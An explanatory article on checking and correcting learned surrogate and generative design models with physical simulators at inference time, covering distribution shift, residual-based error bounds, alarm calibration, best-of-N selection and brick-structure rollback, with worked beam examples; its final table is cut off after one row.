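# Checking and correcting learned models with a physical simulator at inference time

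## Learned models, simulators and the loop that joins them

Engineers use computer simulation to predict how a part or machine will behave before they build it, and scientists use it to study systems they cannot experiment on. A simulator, or solver, is a program that computes physical behaviour from stated equations, such as those for heat flow or the balance of forces in a solid. It needs no data from past cases, but a single run can take hours or days. A neural network trained on finished runs can return an answer for a new case almost at once. However, its answers are reliable only for cases close to those it was trained on, and much design work involves looking for designs that are unlike them.

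One remedy is to use the simulator's output to test or change the learned model's answer while the model is in use. This is grounding at inference, where inference means using a trained model on a new case.

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from industrial simulations, includes simulations of 512 heatsinks, the finned metal blocks that cool processors. The simulator in this example is OpenFOAM, an open-source flow solver, which computed the temperature, air velocity and pressure around each heatsink. Each case has about 4.4 million mesh points on average, and the whole set fills 520 gigabytes. A surrogate is a learned model that imitates a simulator's output with a fraction of the computation. Here it is a network that takes the fin geometry and the heatsink's temperature and returns the surrounding temperature field.

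An inverse model works in the other direction, taking a wanted behaviour, such as a ceiling on the processor's temperature, and proposing fins that would achieve it. Other inverse models take an observed behaviour and propose its cause. Since many fin layouts can meet the same ceiling, inverse models often return a distribution over designs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of design from fixed datasets, write this distribution as p(x | y), the probability of design x given the wanted property y. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the surrogate and search for a design x that it predicts will perform well. Either way, the result is a proposed design whose performance nobody has yet computed from the equations.

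### How a model leaves its training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. A case unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. Shift can come from changes in the world, from the model's own output, or from the search for a better design.

The simplest cause is a new operating condition. In hot rolling, a pair of rollers squeezes a metal slab into sheet, and the result depends on the slab's thickness, its temperature and how far the rollers reduce it. A surrogate trained on one range of these settings may be used on another when the mill changes its product. SIMSHIFT reproduces this by splitting the range of the most influential parameter into separate regions. The surrogate is given simulated results for training from one region and only the input settings from the other. Setinek and colleagues measured how much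 the simulated results differ between the two regions, using a score that runs from 0, when a classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, to 2, when it separates them perfectly. The three preset shifts for the heatsinks score 0.77, 1.77 and 2.00. An engineer can at least detect this kind of shift in advance, because the new setting is an input and can be compared with its recorded range in the training data.

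Prediction over time causes a less visible shift. A rollout is a long prediction made by feeding a model's output back to it as the next input. During training the model usually receives the true state at every step, a practice that *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) describes for a model of changing stress fields, but in use it receives its own last prediction. *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling, 2022) described this difficulty early and called it the distribution shift problem. Some error always remains after training, so after a single step the inputs already come from a slightly different distribution from the true one. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a rollout will be accurate, because the loss averages error over true states and the error that matters in use is on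 predicted states. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) explains this difference for a surrogate of an oil reservoir.

Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, worked out how such errors grow in learned weather forecasts. Write e(t) for the total error at step t and ε(t) for the new error that the model would make even from a perfect input. For small errors,

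e(t) ≈ (J_g + J_ε) · e(t−1) + ε(t)

J_g measures how strongly the real atmosphere amplifies a small disturbance in one step, and J_ε measures how much the model's error changes when its input changes. In a chaotic system, the product of these factors over many steps usually exceeds one, so early errors grow. Cai and Lin also trained a small classifier to tell one-step predictions from real weather states. It was right almost every time, even though the fields looked the same to an expert. The differences it detected could be harmless, but the statistical distance between predicted and real states rose from 0.007 at 6 hours to 1.105 at 168 hours, along with the forecast error. Both would rise with lead time anyway, so stronger evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which a model that predicted the target time in one pass, without taking its own output as input, lost accuracy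 more slowly.

Optimisation causes shift even when nothing changes over time and the operating conditions are familiar. Suppose a designer trains a surrogate f to predict performance and then improves a design x by repeated small steps up the surrogate's gradient, x ← x + η∇f(x), where η sets the step size. These steps tend to lead towards designs that the surrogate overrates, which Kim and colleagues call objective hacking. This is a selection effect. Even if the surrogate underrates designs as often as it overrates them, the design with the highest predicted score will still tend to be one it overrates. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) adds that when the workable designs form a thin sheet inside a large space of possible ones, almost every direction leads off the sheet, and an overestimate there yields a design that is invalid as well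 as poor.

Making a model more accurate on the existing data does not necessarily fix this problem. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) analyses it theoretically and identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error in the final result. Inverse models are also affected, because a request for better performance than any in the data is itself an out-of-distribution input.

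### What it means to trust a simulator

A simulator can correct a learned model only if there is reason to trust the simulator. To judge this, engineers check whether the program solves its equations correctly (verification) and whether those are the right equations for the purpose (validation).

The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment*, part of a NASA-hosted tutorial on computational fluid dynamics, divides verification further. Verifying a code means looking for mistakes in it, for instance by running it on problems with a known exact solution. Verifying a calculation means estimating the error in one result. The engineer repeats the run on finer and finer grids and uses the change between grids to calculate an error band. Validation, unlike either kind of verification, requires an experiment. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, engineers can validate a code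 only for a range of applications for which measurements exist, not as a whole, and its output beyond that range counts as prediction.

So a solver, too, is untested over most of its range. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Modellers can validate an ice-sheet model against the past decade's movement of the line where the ice begins to float, but they use the model to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100. For this reason, Jakeman and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They also find learned models harder to verify. A classical method usually has a theoretical rate at which its error should fall as the grid gets finer, and a bug shows up as a failure to reach that rate. No such rate is known for most neural networks. In practice developers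 measure accuracy on held-out test data, which Jakeman and colleagues consider insufficient.

"Trusted" can therefore mean two things. If the surrogate only has to reproduce a solver, a verified solver is enough to check it, even where the solver's equations describe the world badly. If the question is whether the heatsink will keep the processor cool, the solver must also have been validated for such heatsinks, or the user must have a good argument for extending it to them. There is usually some such argument, because conservation of energy also holds for an unfamiliar fin, whereas a fitted curve has no comparable support outside its data. The argument has limits, though, because a simulator with the wrong equations will confirm wrong answers.

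### Physics in training and physics in use

Much research builds physics into models during training, and the results are easily confused with grounding at inference. One method adds the governing equations to the training loss. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, writes the loss of a physics-informed neural network as a sum of three squared terms: the mismatch with any measured data, the violation of the boundary conditions, and the residual. The residual is what remains when a predicted solution is substituted into the governing equations, and it is zero for an exact solution. Training reduces the sum at a chosen set of points. After training, the network can predict solutions without evaluating the equations again.

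Another method runs a solver during training. In *Solver-in-the-Loop*, Um, Brand and colleagues (2020) trained networks to correct the errors that a fluid solver makes on a coarse grid, and compared ways of supplying the training examples. Some networks learned from ordinary solver runs computed beforehand, and others from runs that a fixed procedure had already corrected. With the solver in the loop, the solver took each step from the state the network had just corrected, and the training signal passed back through as many as 128 steps. The network thus learned from the kind of states that its own corrections produce, which should help it handle the feedback of errors in a rollout. Um and colleagues report improvements of more than 70% over the precomputed approaches.

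Their finished system still alternates between the network and the coarse solver at inference, but the solver is used to produce the prediction. No separate computation checks whether the predicted flow is correct.

In reinforcement learning, a simulator scores the designs or actions that a model tries during training, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the score. Here too, what the model learns is stored in its weights, so the simulator isn't needed at inference time.

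All these methods can make a model better on average over the cases that training covered. They are useful alongside a simulator because a better first answer leaves less to correct. They add computation mainly during training, while a check at inference takes simulator time for every answer it examines but provides evidence about that particular case. Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between offline optimisation, where nobody can evaluate the true objective after collecting the initial data, and online optimisation, where new evaluations remain possible but require further resources. Offline methods have to keep to designs that resemble the data. A designer who can run a simulator can try less familiar designs, because the simulation will reveal a bad one before anyone builds it.

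### The loop, worked on a beam

Grounding at inference follows a common loop. The learned model proposes an answer, the simulator computes what the equations imply for it, and a rule compares the two. The system then accepts the answer, corrects it and repeats the loop, or abstains by returning no answer or passing the case to a person.

A beam is small enough to follow by hand. Clamp it at one end and hang a fixed weight from the other: the free end sinks by an amount proportional to the cube of the length. In suitably scaled units the deflection is L³, and this formula can play the simulator. For the surrogate, take a quadratic fitted by least squares to the true deflection for lengths between 1 and 2. With u = L − 1.5, it is

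3.375 + 6.9u + 4.5u²

For lengths between 1 and 2, the fit's error never exceeds 0.05 on deflections that run from 1 to 8, so a test on held-out lengths from that range would not reveal a problem. At L = 3, however, it predicts 23.85 when the true deflection is 27, an error of 3.15. The quadratic has no cubic term, so for long beams it falls further below the true curve as length increases.

A search for the longest beam whose deflection stays within 27 follows the quadratic surrogate to L = 3.15, where the predicted deflection is exactly 27. The true deflection there is 31.2, almost 16% over the limit. Because the search favours longer beams, it moves into the region where the surrogate underestimates deflection and makes the design look better than it is. Nothing in the surrogate's output reveals this error.

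One simulator run reveals the error and helps correct it. The true deflection is 31.2/27 = 1.157 times the predicted one. Multiplying the whole quadratic by that ratio and searching again gives L = 2.97. Repeating these steps once, with a new simulator run, gives L = 3.004, close to the correct answer of 3.

| Simulator run | Proposed length | True deflection | Against the limit of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
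| 1 | 3.15 | 31.24 | 15.7% over |
| 2 | 2.97 | 26.32 | 2.5% under |
| 3 | 3.004 | 27.12 | 0.4% over |
| 4 | 2.999 | 26.98 | 0.1% under |

An engineer who treats 27 as a hard limit could stop at the second beam, which is slightly shorter than necessary but has passed the check. One who allows a 1% tolerance could stop at the third. If the proposals never settled, the system would abstain after reaching a cap on the number of runs.

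The repair works because the ratio of the simulated value to the fitted value hardly changes between proposals, going from 1.157 to 1.128 to 1.133. It is accurate only locally. At L = 1.5, where the original quadratic was exact, the rescaled one is about 13% too high. The loop also can't correct errors in the simulator itself. The cube law holds for slender beams that bend a little, so if the real beam bends too far, the loop will still converge, but on the wrong length. An engineer choosing a single length could search with the simulator alone. The surrogate is useful when a design has dozens of dimensions and the search must consider thousands of candidates, because the simulator then needs to run only the most promising ones.

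Rescaling is one of several corrections, and methods differ mainly in the form of simulator output they use in the loop. The simplest form is a pass/fail test. The simulated value of 31.2 exceeds the limit of 27, so the beam fails and the model must propose another.

If the simulator can also supply a gradient, it gives the direction and rough size of the correction. At L = 3.15 the true deflection rises by 3L², or 29.8, per unit of length, and the excess is 4.24. Reducing L by 4.24/29.8 = 0.14 gives 3.007 in one step.

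When a model offers many candidates, simulator output can be used to weight them to find out which are credible. Suppose someone measures a deflection of 27, with a standard error of 2, and wants to infer the length. An inverse model gives candidate lengths of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.15, for which the simulator computes deflections of 24.4, 27 and 31.2. If measurement error is normally distributed, the candidates receive 28%, 65% and 7% of the total weight.

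When a learned model makes predictions over time, the solver can provide a state to replace the model's own. Duraisamy describes a scheme where the surrogate advances a flow by a number of steps, the full solver runs for a few, and the surrogate continues from the solver's state. Errors then grow only while the surrogate is running. He suggests monitoring the residual to decide when to switch to the solver.

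A run can also become new training data. Adding the pair (3.15, 31.2) to the beam data gives the next fit a point in the region where the search is going. Unlike a rejection, this changes the model for every later question. Finally, the output can be text. For example, a language model that designs parts can read that the deflection exceeds the limit by 4.2 and propose a shorter beam.

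## How learned models fail outside their training data, and how physics reveals it

The quadratic surrogate for the beam was accurate for lengths between 1 and 2 but badly wrong at 3, and nothing in its output showed which predictions were wrong. Running a simulator alongside a learned model is worthwhile if such failures are common in practice and the simulator can detect them with an acceptable amount of computation.

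### The argument and its weak points

Training adjusts a surrogate until it reproduces a set of finished simulations. This constrains its predictions near those cases but does little to constrain them elsewhere, so two surrogates can agree on every training case and still disagree on a new one. A solver's accuracy depends on its equations and the fineness of its grid rather than on training examples. Because the surrogate and solver fail for different reasons, a large disagreement between them on a new case is good evidence that the surrogate has failed.

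Each step of this argument has exceptions. Some surrogates extrapolate well, and checking them uses simulator time without finding errors. Solvers also depend partly on data, since engineers fit material constants and turbulence models to measurements. A solver grid that resolves thick fins may be too coarse for thin ones. A surrogate trained on the solver that checks it shares any mistake in that solver's equations. The check must also compare the quantity the engineer needs, because a prediction can be right on average over a part and wrong where the part will crack.

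### How large the failures are

SIMSHIFT, the benchmark that supplied the heatsink example, also contains 5,000 simulations of hot rolling, 4,000 of a punch bending a metal sheet and 3,195 of the stresses in an electric motor's rotor at very high speed. Setinek and colleagues trained several types of network on one range of settings and tested them on another. They mainly report errors for networks adapted to the new range, alongside the change from ordinary training. The errors shown here are for the ordinary networks under the medium shift, calculated by adding that change back. They are normalised root-mean-square errors, averaged over all predicted fields.

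| Task | Network | Error in range | Error out of range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | GraphSAGE | 0.024 | 0.261 | 11 |
| Hot rolling | PointNet | 0.035 | 0.305 | 9 |
| Hot rolling | Transolver | 0.028 | 0.939 | 34 |
| Heatsink | Transolver | 0.225 | 0.560 | 2.5 |
| Sheet forming | Transolver | 0.067 | 0.072 | 1.1 |
| Motor | Transolver | 0.059 | 0.057 | 1.0 |

The motor is one of the exceptions. The Transolver, a network based on the attention mechanism of language models, was no less accurate there outside its training range than within it. Hot rolling is more worrying. GraphSAGE, which passes information between neighbouring mesh points, and the Transolver were almost equally accurate within the training range, but outside it the Transolver's error was more than three times GraphSAGE's. An engineer who compared them on held-out cases from the original range would have had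 no reason to expect this, and the Transolver's good results on the motor and the sheet would have been misleading.

Developers train physics foundation models on many kinds of equation, aiming to reuse one model across all of them. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such architectures on eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, chaotic flows and chemicals that react as they spread. Each model received five frames of a simulated process and predicted the next ten.

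The tests form a 5×5 grid. One axis is the complexity of the starting field, and the other is the amount of change between frames. Training covered three cells on the diagonal: simple fields with small changes, medium with medium, and complex with large. The remaining 22 cells either recombine these levels or go beyond them on one or both axes. To express the harm done by a shift, Chu and colleagues divide a model's error in a cell by its own average error in the three training cells:

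ShiftDamage = E(shifted cell) / mean of E(training cells)

Here E is the size of the difference between the predicted and true fields, relative to the size of the true field. A ShiftDamage of 1 means no harm. When the change between frames lay outside the trained range, the mean ShiftDamage was about 4.8, but the median was only 1.9. The mean is high because some models had very small errors to begin with, which made their ratios large. E itself roughly doubled, from 0.225 to 0.428, which is a fairer summary of the typical case. ShiftDamage was much higher for waves, at around 9. Unfamiliar starting fields did less harm, with a median of 1.3, and in some cells the error fell.

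Chu and colleagues created the time shift by running one dense simulation and keeping either every frame or only some of them. Familiar and unfamiliar spacings therefore come from the same computed motion, so the shift did not affect the solver, which does not depend on the training data. The networks had learned to predict ahead by certain time intervals and did poorly at others. The test is narrow because the equations never changed between training and use.

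The usual remedies helped little. Training on more complex examples lowered the error at unfamiliar spacings from 0.436 to 0.424. At equal model size, pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dynamics. A model's error on the first predicted frame had almost no correlation (0.04) with the factor by which its error grew over ten frames, so a low initial error did not indicate slower error growth.

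### Adapting the model without a simulator

An alternative approach adapts the network to the new cases without running a simulator. It needs only the inputs of those cases, which SIMSHIFT supplies during training. An extra term in the training loss favored similar internal representations of old and new settings. For GraphSAGE on hot rolling, this reduced the out-of-range error from 0.261 to 0.199, which is still about eight times the original in-range error.

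Adaptation can also lower a model's average error while making an important prediction worse. On sheet forming, it lowered GraphSAGE's average field error from 0.181 to 0.149, but the error in the stress through the middle of the sheet, which engineers use to judge the part, rose from 0.175 to 0.705. A developer who has only the new inputs cannot detect this, but a few simulator runs in the new range would show it.

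Test-time adaptation adjusts a model once it is in use, when the original training data may no longer be available. *Towards Accurate Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Surrogates* proposed one such method for simulation data, which aligns the internal features of new cases with those of old ones. Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues (2026) developed another in *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* and tested it on SIMSHIFT.

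A simulation may have a million output values, but the adaptation uses only a small batch of inputs, so ordinary statistics of the features are unreliable. The method therefore stores eight training cases chosen to be as informative as possible. If each row of a matrix Z holds the internal features of one case, the D-optimal choice maximises det(ZᵀZ), which favours cases that differ from one another in many directions. When new inputs arrive, the method adjusts the network's normalisation layers to bring the mean and variance of the new features closer to the stored ones. A penalty on the error for the eight stored cases keeps the adjustment from degrading what the network learned in training. To choose the size of the adjustment, the method compares errors on the stored cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs.

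The improvements on SIMSHIFT were small. The error fell from 0.561 to 0.545 on hot rolling, from 0.161 to 0.157 on sheet forming and from 0.747 to 0.738 on heatsinks, and it did not change on the motor. Still, it never rose, whereas two older methods often made the model worse, and one of them more than tripled the hot-rolling error. This approach also has little room to improve. Even when Zimmel and colleagues used the hidden correct answers to choose the best settings, the hot-rolling error fell by only about 6%, to 0.529.

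Zimmel and colleagues' headline gain of up to 7% appears to come from a different task, in which a generative model lays out material to conduct heat. The average thermal compliance of its designs, where lower is better, fell from 0.577 × 10⁻³ to 0.537 × 10⁻³. The new range contained only 39 cases, and the standard deviations were about as large as the averages. A finite-element solver computed these scores, and they left out designs that failed structurally, a filter that someone using the method without a simulator would not have.

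Adaptation takes less than a second and can be done before a simulator check, so there is little reason not to try it. However, it uses no information about how the physical system behaves in the new range. It can make an unfamiliar input resemble the training inputs, but this helps only if the relationship between inputs and outputs is the same in the new range.

### Fitting the last layer to the equations

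NOVA does much better, and it does so by bringing the equations back. This method, which Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026) present in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, trains a network on simulated examples but leaves its last layer open. For each new case the network produces a set of patterns, and the last layer adds them together in proportions θ. Substituting this sum into the governing equations, the boundary conditions and the initial conditions gives one equation for every point checked. For linear physics these form a system Mθ = d, and NOVA chooses the proportions that minimise

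‖Mθ − d‖² + λ‖θ‖²

where λ discourages extreme values. This has a direct solution and needs no simulated answer for the new case. For nonlinear physics, the method holds some terms at their latest estimate, solves, and repeats.

Wei and colleagues also searched for a network structure that suits this procedure. They trained each of 200 candidates briefly, fitted its last layer to the equations, and ranked the candidates by the resulting error. In their reaction-diffusion test, the best candidates were not those with the lowest training loss.

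In that test, the training cases started from random noise and the out-of-distribution cases from regular geometric patterns. The error of a standard neural operator, a network that maps whole functions to other functions, rose from 0.008 to 0.79, while NOVA's rose from 0.0029 to 0.0046. For flow through channels, Wei and colleagues trained on 45 layouts with one to three inlets and tested on layouts with four. NOVA's error roughly doubled, from 0.044 to 0.095, compared with 0.51 for a purely data-driven network. Across their out-of-distribution tests, NOVA was 5 to 173 times more accurate than the data-driven models.

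Those competitors had no access to the equations at inference, so the comparison reflects the benefit of that access as well as the benefit of a better network. NOVA is close to being a solver, since the network supplies patterns and the equations determine how much of each to use. It is therefore more evidence for using physics at inference than an alternative to it. The tests are all two-dimensional, and the method can give a wrong answer without any warning when the network's patterns cannot represent the new solution, as in one heat-flow test where its error rose tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.030. Measuring how far the fitted solution is from satisfying the equations could provide a warning.

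### Re-simulating a design

The most direct physical check is to run the simulator on the proposed design and compare the result with the model's prediction. Wei and colleagues did this for fluidic chips, small plates with channels that carry liquid past living cells. A generative model produced the channel layouts while a surrogate steered it towards those with a low pressure drop. They generated ten chips with guidance and ten without, and computed the true pressure drops with a flow solver. With NOVA as the surrogate, guidance reduced the pressure drop by about 15% on average. With the data-driven network, guidance produced no significant improvement, even though it had steered the designs towards lower predicted pressure drops throughout. Without the solver, the designs guided by the two surrogates might have seemed equally successful.

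Re-simulation is usually the only check of this kind for an inverse model, because the model returns a design and no predicted field to test against the equations. When the output is a possible cause of an observation, a successful re-simulation shows that this cause could have produced it, but another cause might have done so too.

### What a residual reveals about the error

If a surrogate predicts a whole field, we can check it with less computation than solving the governing equations by computing the field's residual in them. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) uses the example of fluid seeping through porous rock. On a grid, the equations for the pressure u become a linear system Au = b, where A describes how easily fluid passes between neighbouring points and b describes the sources. Solving the system takes repeated passes over the grid, while computing the residual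 b − Au for a predicted u takes one multiplication by A.

Let û be the predicted field. Its residual is r = b − Aû, and its error is e = u − û. Since b = Au,

r = Au − Aû = Ae, and therefore e = A⁻¹r

The residual thus contains full information about the error, but in a distorted form. Removing the distortion exactly means solving a system as large as the original one. A bound is easier to obtain. From e = A⁻¹r it follows that ‖e‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖‖r‖, and from b = Au that ‖b‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖u‖. Combining the two gives

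‖e‖/‖u‖ ≤ κ · ‖r‖/‖b‖, where κ = ‖A‖‖A⁻¹‖

The condition number κ of A is the ratio of the largest factor by which A stretches a vector to the smallest. Errors along the direction that A stretches least barely change the residual.

A system with two unknowns shows this. Let A be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and let b = (1, 0.01). The true solution is (1, 1), and κ is 100. Suppose a surrogate predicts (1, 0). The residual is (0, 0.01), only about 1% of the size of b, but the error is (0, 1). Since the true solution has size 1.414, the relative error is 71%, which is within the bound of 100%.

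| Prediction | Relative residual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1% | 71% |
| (1.01, 1) | 1% | 0.7% |
| (1.1, 1) | 10% | 7% |

The first two predictions have equal residuals, but the error of one is a hundred times that of the other. A 5% threshold on the residual would accept the useless first prediction and reject the third, whose error is ten times smaller.

Real systems can be much worse conditioned. For steady diffusion through a uniform square, the standard equations on a 128 × 128 grid have a condition number of about 6,600. A relative residual of 10⁻⁶ guarantees a relative error below 0.7%, but a residual of 1% gives no useful bound. The errors that barely affect the residual in such problems are broad and smooth, such as a pressure that is too high across the middle of the rock. Fine-grained noise, by contrast, can produce a large residual even when the field is accurate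 enough for any practical purpose.

An engineer who needs only one number from the solution can weight the residual to find the error in that number. If the number is cᵀu, such as an average pressure over part of the rock, its error is cᵀA⁻¹r, which equals zᵀr if z solves Aᵀz = c. Finding z takes one additional solve, and the same z works for every prediction that shares the matrix A. In the small example, z is (1, 0) for the first unknown, and the weighted residual shows that the prediction (1, 0) has no error in that unknown. For the second unknown, z is (0, 100), and the weighted residual gives the true error of 1. Reusing z saves less computation in shape design because each new shape changes A.

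For nonlinear equations, the same relation holds approximately when the error is small, with A replaced by the matrix of local slopes. When the error is large, the relation can fail. For example, a compressed strip can buckle to the left or right, and a surrogate that predicts the wrong side may still satisfy the equations perfectly. In a rollout, the residual measures the new error made at each step, but error carried over from earlier steps may grow without raising the residual. The ANCHOR method monitors a running average of the residual and switches back to a solver when the average rises too high.

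### Setting the alarm

The same residual can accompany very different errors, so developers need to calibrate the alarm against known errors. They run the solver on a sample of predictions, record each prediction's residual and error, and look for a residual threshold below which large errors are rare enough. Even the solver's own solution leaves a residual after conversion to the surrogate's coarser grid, so the threshold cannot realistically be lower than that.

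The surrogate must also be able to reach the tolerated error. In the seepage problem, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 examples lowered the neural operator's relative error only from 0.92% to 0.49%, even without distribution shift. An engineer who needs 0.1% would therefore have to reject nearly every prediction and may as well use the solver from the start. Huang and Stuart conclude that surrogates are most competitive where moderate accuracy is enough, and that using them reliably will require both ways to detect bad predictions and solvers to verify, correct or replace them.

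How strict the threshold should be depends on how much worse it is to let a bad design through (a miss) than to waste a simulator run (a false alarm). If a miss is as bad as N wasted runs, a run is worthwhile when the probability that a prediction with a given residual is bad exceeds 1/N. For example, if N is 100, the engineer should simulate any design with more than a 1% chance of being bad.

Now suppose that an alarm catches 90% of bad predictions and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and that a simulator run always settles the matter. Among 1,000 predictions of which 50 are bad, it flags 45 bad ones and 95 good ones and misses 5. That makes 140 runs plus 5 misses, at a total cost of 640 runs. The same calculation for a larger share of bad predictions gives a different ranking:

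| Policy for 1,000 predictions | Cost if 5% are bad | Cost if 50% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every prediction | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Simulate the flagged ones | 640 | 5,500 |
| Simulate all of them | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The alarm has the lowest total loss of any policy while bad predictions are rare. After a severe shift, its loss is more than five times that of simulating everything, although its detection rates are unchanged. A calibration sample taken from the familiar range will therefore make an alarm look better than it is, so some of the sample should come from the region where the design search is heading. Simulating a few randomly chosen unflagged predictions also helps, because it is the only way to estimate how many bad predictions the alarm misses.

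### When there is no full residual

Computing a residual requires every quantity in the equations, and many surrogates predict only some of them. In one of Huang and Stuart's test problems, airflow around a vehicle, the surrogate predicts the pressure on the body's surface. The equations of motion apply in the surrounding air and involve its velocity and how pressure and velocity vary from point to point, none of which the surrogate provides. A large part of the surrogate's speed advantage comes from not predicting the flow in that volume, but without the flow the residual can't be computed to check the prediction. A surrogate that predicts only the temperature around a heatsink has the same problem, because the energy balance includes the heat carried by moving air.

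Partial checks remain possible. For example, in low-speed flow the pressure coefficient should not rise noticeably above 1, its value where the oncoming air comes to rest. But many wrong fields would pass this test. Setinek and colleagues scored their networks on somewhat stronger checks, such as whether the predicted fields obey the law governing the material's permanent deformation. For hot rolling in the new range, the ordinary networks with larger errors also had larger inconsistencies. For sheet forming the order was reversed, and the Transolver had the smallest field error of three networks (0.072 against 0.152 and 0.181) but the largest violation of the material law. A partial check can prove a prediction wrong, but passing it is weak evidence of accuracy, and an engineer who needs stronger evidence has to re-simulate.

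### Warning signs that need no physics

Some checks need no physical equations. One is to train several surrogates and measure how far their predictions differ. For the beam, we can fit three quadratics to lengths from 1 to 1.8, from 1.1 to 1.9 and from 1.2 to 2. At L = 1.5 their predictions lie within 0.02 of one another. At L = 3 they are 23.1, 23.8 and 24.4, so their disagreement is more than fifty times larger, which is a clear warning. But the true deflection is 27, well outside their range. All three lack a cubic term, and comparing quadratics with one another cannot reveal that omission. Neural networks in an ensemble can likewise share errors when they have the same structure and training data.

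Another is the distance between a new input and the training data, which takes almost no compute and is available before the model runs. But it does not show how accurate the model is at that distance. Beams of length 0.5 and 2.5 are equally far outside the range from 1 to 2, and the original quadratic is off by 0.85 in both cases. That is an error of 5% for the longer beam, but it makes the prediction for the shorter one nearly eight times the true deflection. In SIMSHIFT, GraphSAGE and the Transolver were tested on the same shift in hot rolling, so no measure computed from the inputs alone could have predicted that one would do much worse than the other.

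These signals are most useful for deciding which cases to simulate. Developers of learned interatomic potentials, which predict the energy and forces of a set of atoms, use a model's uncertainty to decide when to run a quantum calculation. When a physical likelihood reweights a model's samples, a sharp fall in the effective number of samples can also be a warning sign. When a residual is available, an engineer can combine it with ensemble disagreement, since a smooth error that barely affects the residual may still differ between networks. If all the networks make the same smooth error, neither signal will show it, and only simulating the case will reveal it.

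## Generating candidates and rejecting those the simulator fails

A generative model can return a different design each time it receives the same request. The simplest way to use a simulator with such a model is to generate several designs, simulate them and discard the failures. This works with any simulator that can return a pass/fail result or a score, whereas steering a model during generation usually also requires gradients. However, this method can only select from the designs the model generates, so it depends on how often the model produces a good one.

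### How many candidates to generate

In best-of-N selection, the model generates N complete candidates, the simulator tests all of them, and the system keeps the best. If each candidate passes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Setting this to 95% gives N = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. BrickGPT, a language model that designs toy-brick structures from text, provides a realistic value of p. When Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, ran it once on each of 250 requests with no physical checks, 12.8% of the structures were stable. At that rate, 22 candidates give a 95% chance of at least one stable structure. Distribution shift can make p much smaller:

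| Chance that one candidate passes | Candidates needed for 95% | Chance of success with 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 11 | 99.8% |
| 12.8% | 22 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.2% |

A force analysis of a brick structure takes about 0.35 seconds, so 2,995 of them take about 17 minutes. The same number of hour-long flow simulations would take about four months. An engineer can detect a low pass rate early, though. If the chance p that a candidate passes were 12.8%, 22 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so such a run suggests that the request lies outside the model's range and that the system should abstain.

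The formula also assumes that p is the same for every request, while 12.8% is an average over 250 requests. Suppose the model succeeds 25.6% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 12.8%, but 22 candidates per request would solve only half of the requests, and no number of candidates would solve the rest. Milder variation has a smaller effect, but it always lowers the overall success rate with 22 candidates below 95%.

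### Rejecting single bricks and rolling back

When a model builds a design piece by piece, checks can begin before the design is complete. Pun and colleagues made BrickGPT by fine-tuning a language model with one billion parameters on more than 47,000 structures, all of them stable according to a force analysis. It outputs one brick per line, giving the brick's dimensions and its position in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid, and works from the bottom layer to the top. With all its checks switched on, inference runs as follows:

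1. The model proposes a brick. The program checks that the brick is one of eight available types, lies inside the grid and does not overlap an earlier brick. If it fails, the model samples another.
2. When the model signals that the structure is complete, a solver computes the forces on every brick and marks the unstable ones.
3. If there are any, the program deletes the first unstable brick and everything generated after it. It analyses what is left and cuts again until the remainder is stable.
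4. The model continues from there. After 100 rollbacks the program returns the structure it has, stable or not.

The force analysis in step 2 looks for a set of forces that would hold the whole structure still. On each brick, the forces F and the torques τ must each sum to zero. The solver minimises

Σ over bricks of ( |ΣF| + |Στ| + α·D_max + β·ΣD )

where D stands for the friction forces that keep a brick attached to its neighbours and D_max for the largest of them on that brick. The weights α and β are very small, so the solver balances the bricks first and then prefers the solution with the least friction. Contact forces must also be equal and opposite, and two bricks cannot push together and pull apart at the same connection. A brick scores 0 if its forces do not balance or if it needs more friction than a connection can supply, which Pun and colleagues set at 0.98 newtons. Otherwise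 it scores 1 − D_max/0.98, so a brick whose most heavily loaded connection needs 0.49 newtons scores 0.5.

Running this force analysis after every brick would add time and, more seriously, reject good designs, because many structures are unstable when half built but stable when complete. For example, BrickGPT builds upwards, so if a brick hangs from the brick above it, the model places the hanging brick first, when nothing holds it in place. A force analysis at that point would reject the brick, and the model could never produce the design. A check on a partial design should therefore look only for faults that later pieces cannot repair, such as collisions, since two overlapping bricks will still overlap however the structure continues.

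Rollback only partly avoids this difficulty, because the part it keeps must be stable by itself. If a structure with a hanging brick fails higher up, the cut may remove the hanging brick's support, and the program will then cut back further than it needed to for the original fault.

Pun and colleagues measured the contribution of each check on the same 250 requests:

| Checks | Valid structures | Stable structures |
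|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.8% |
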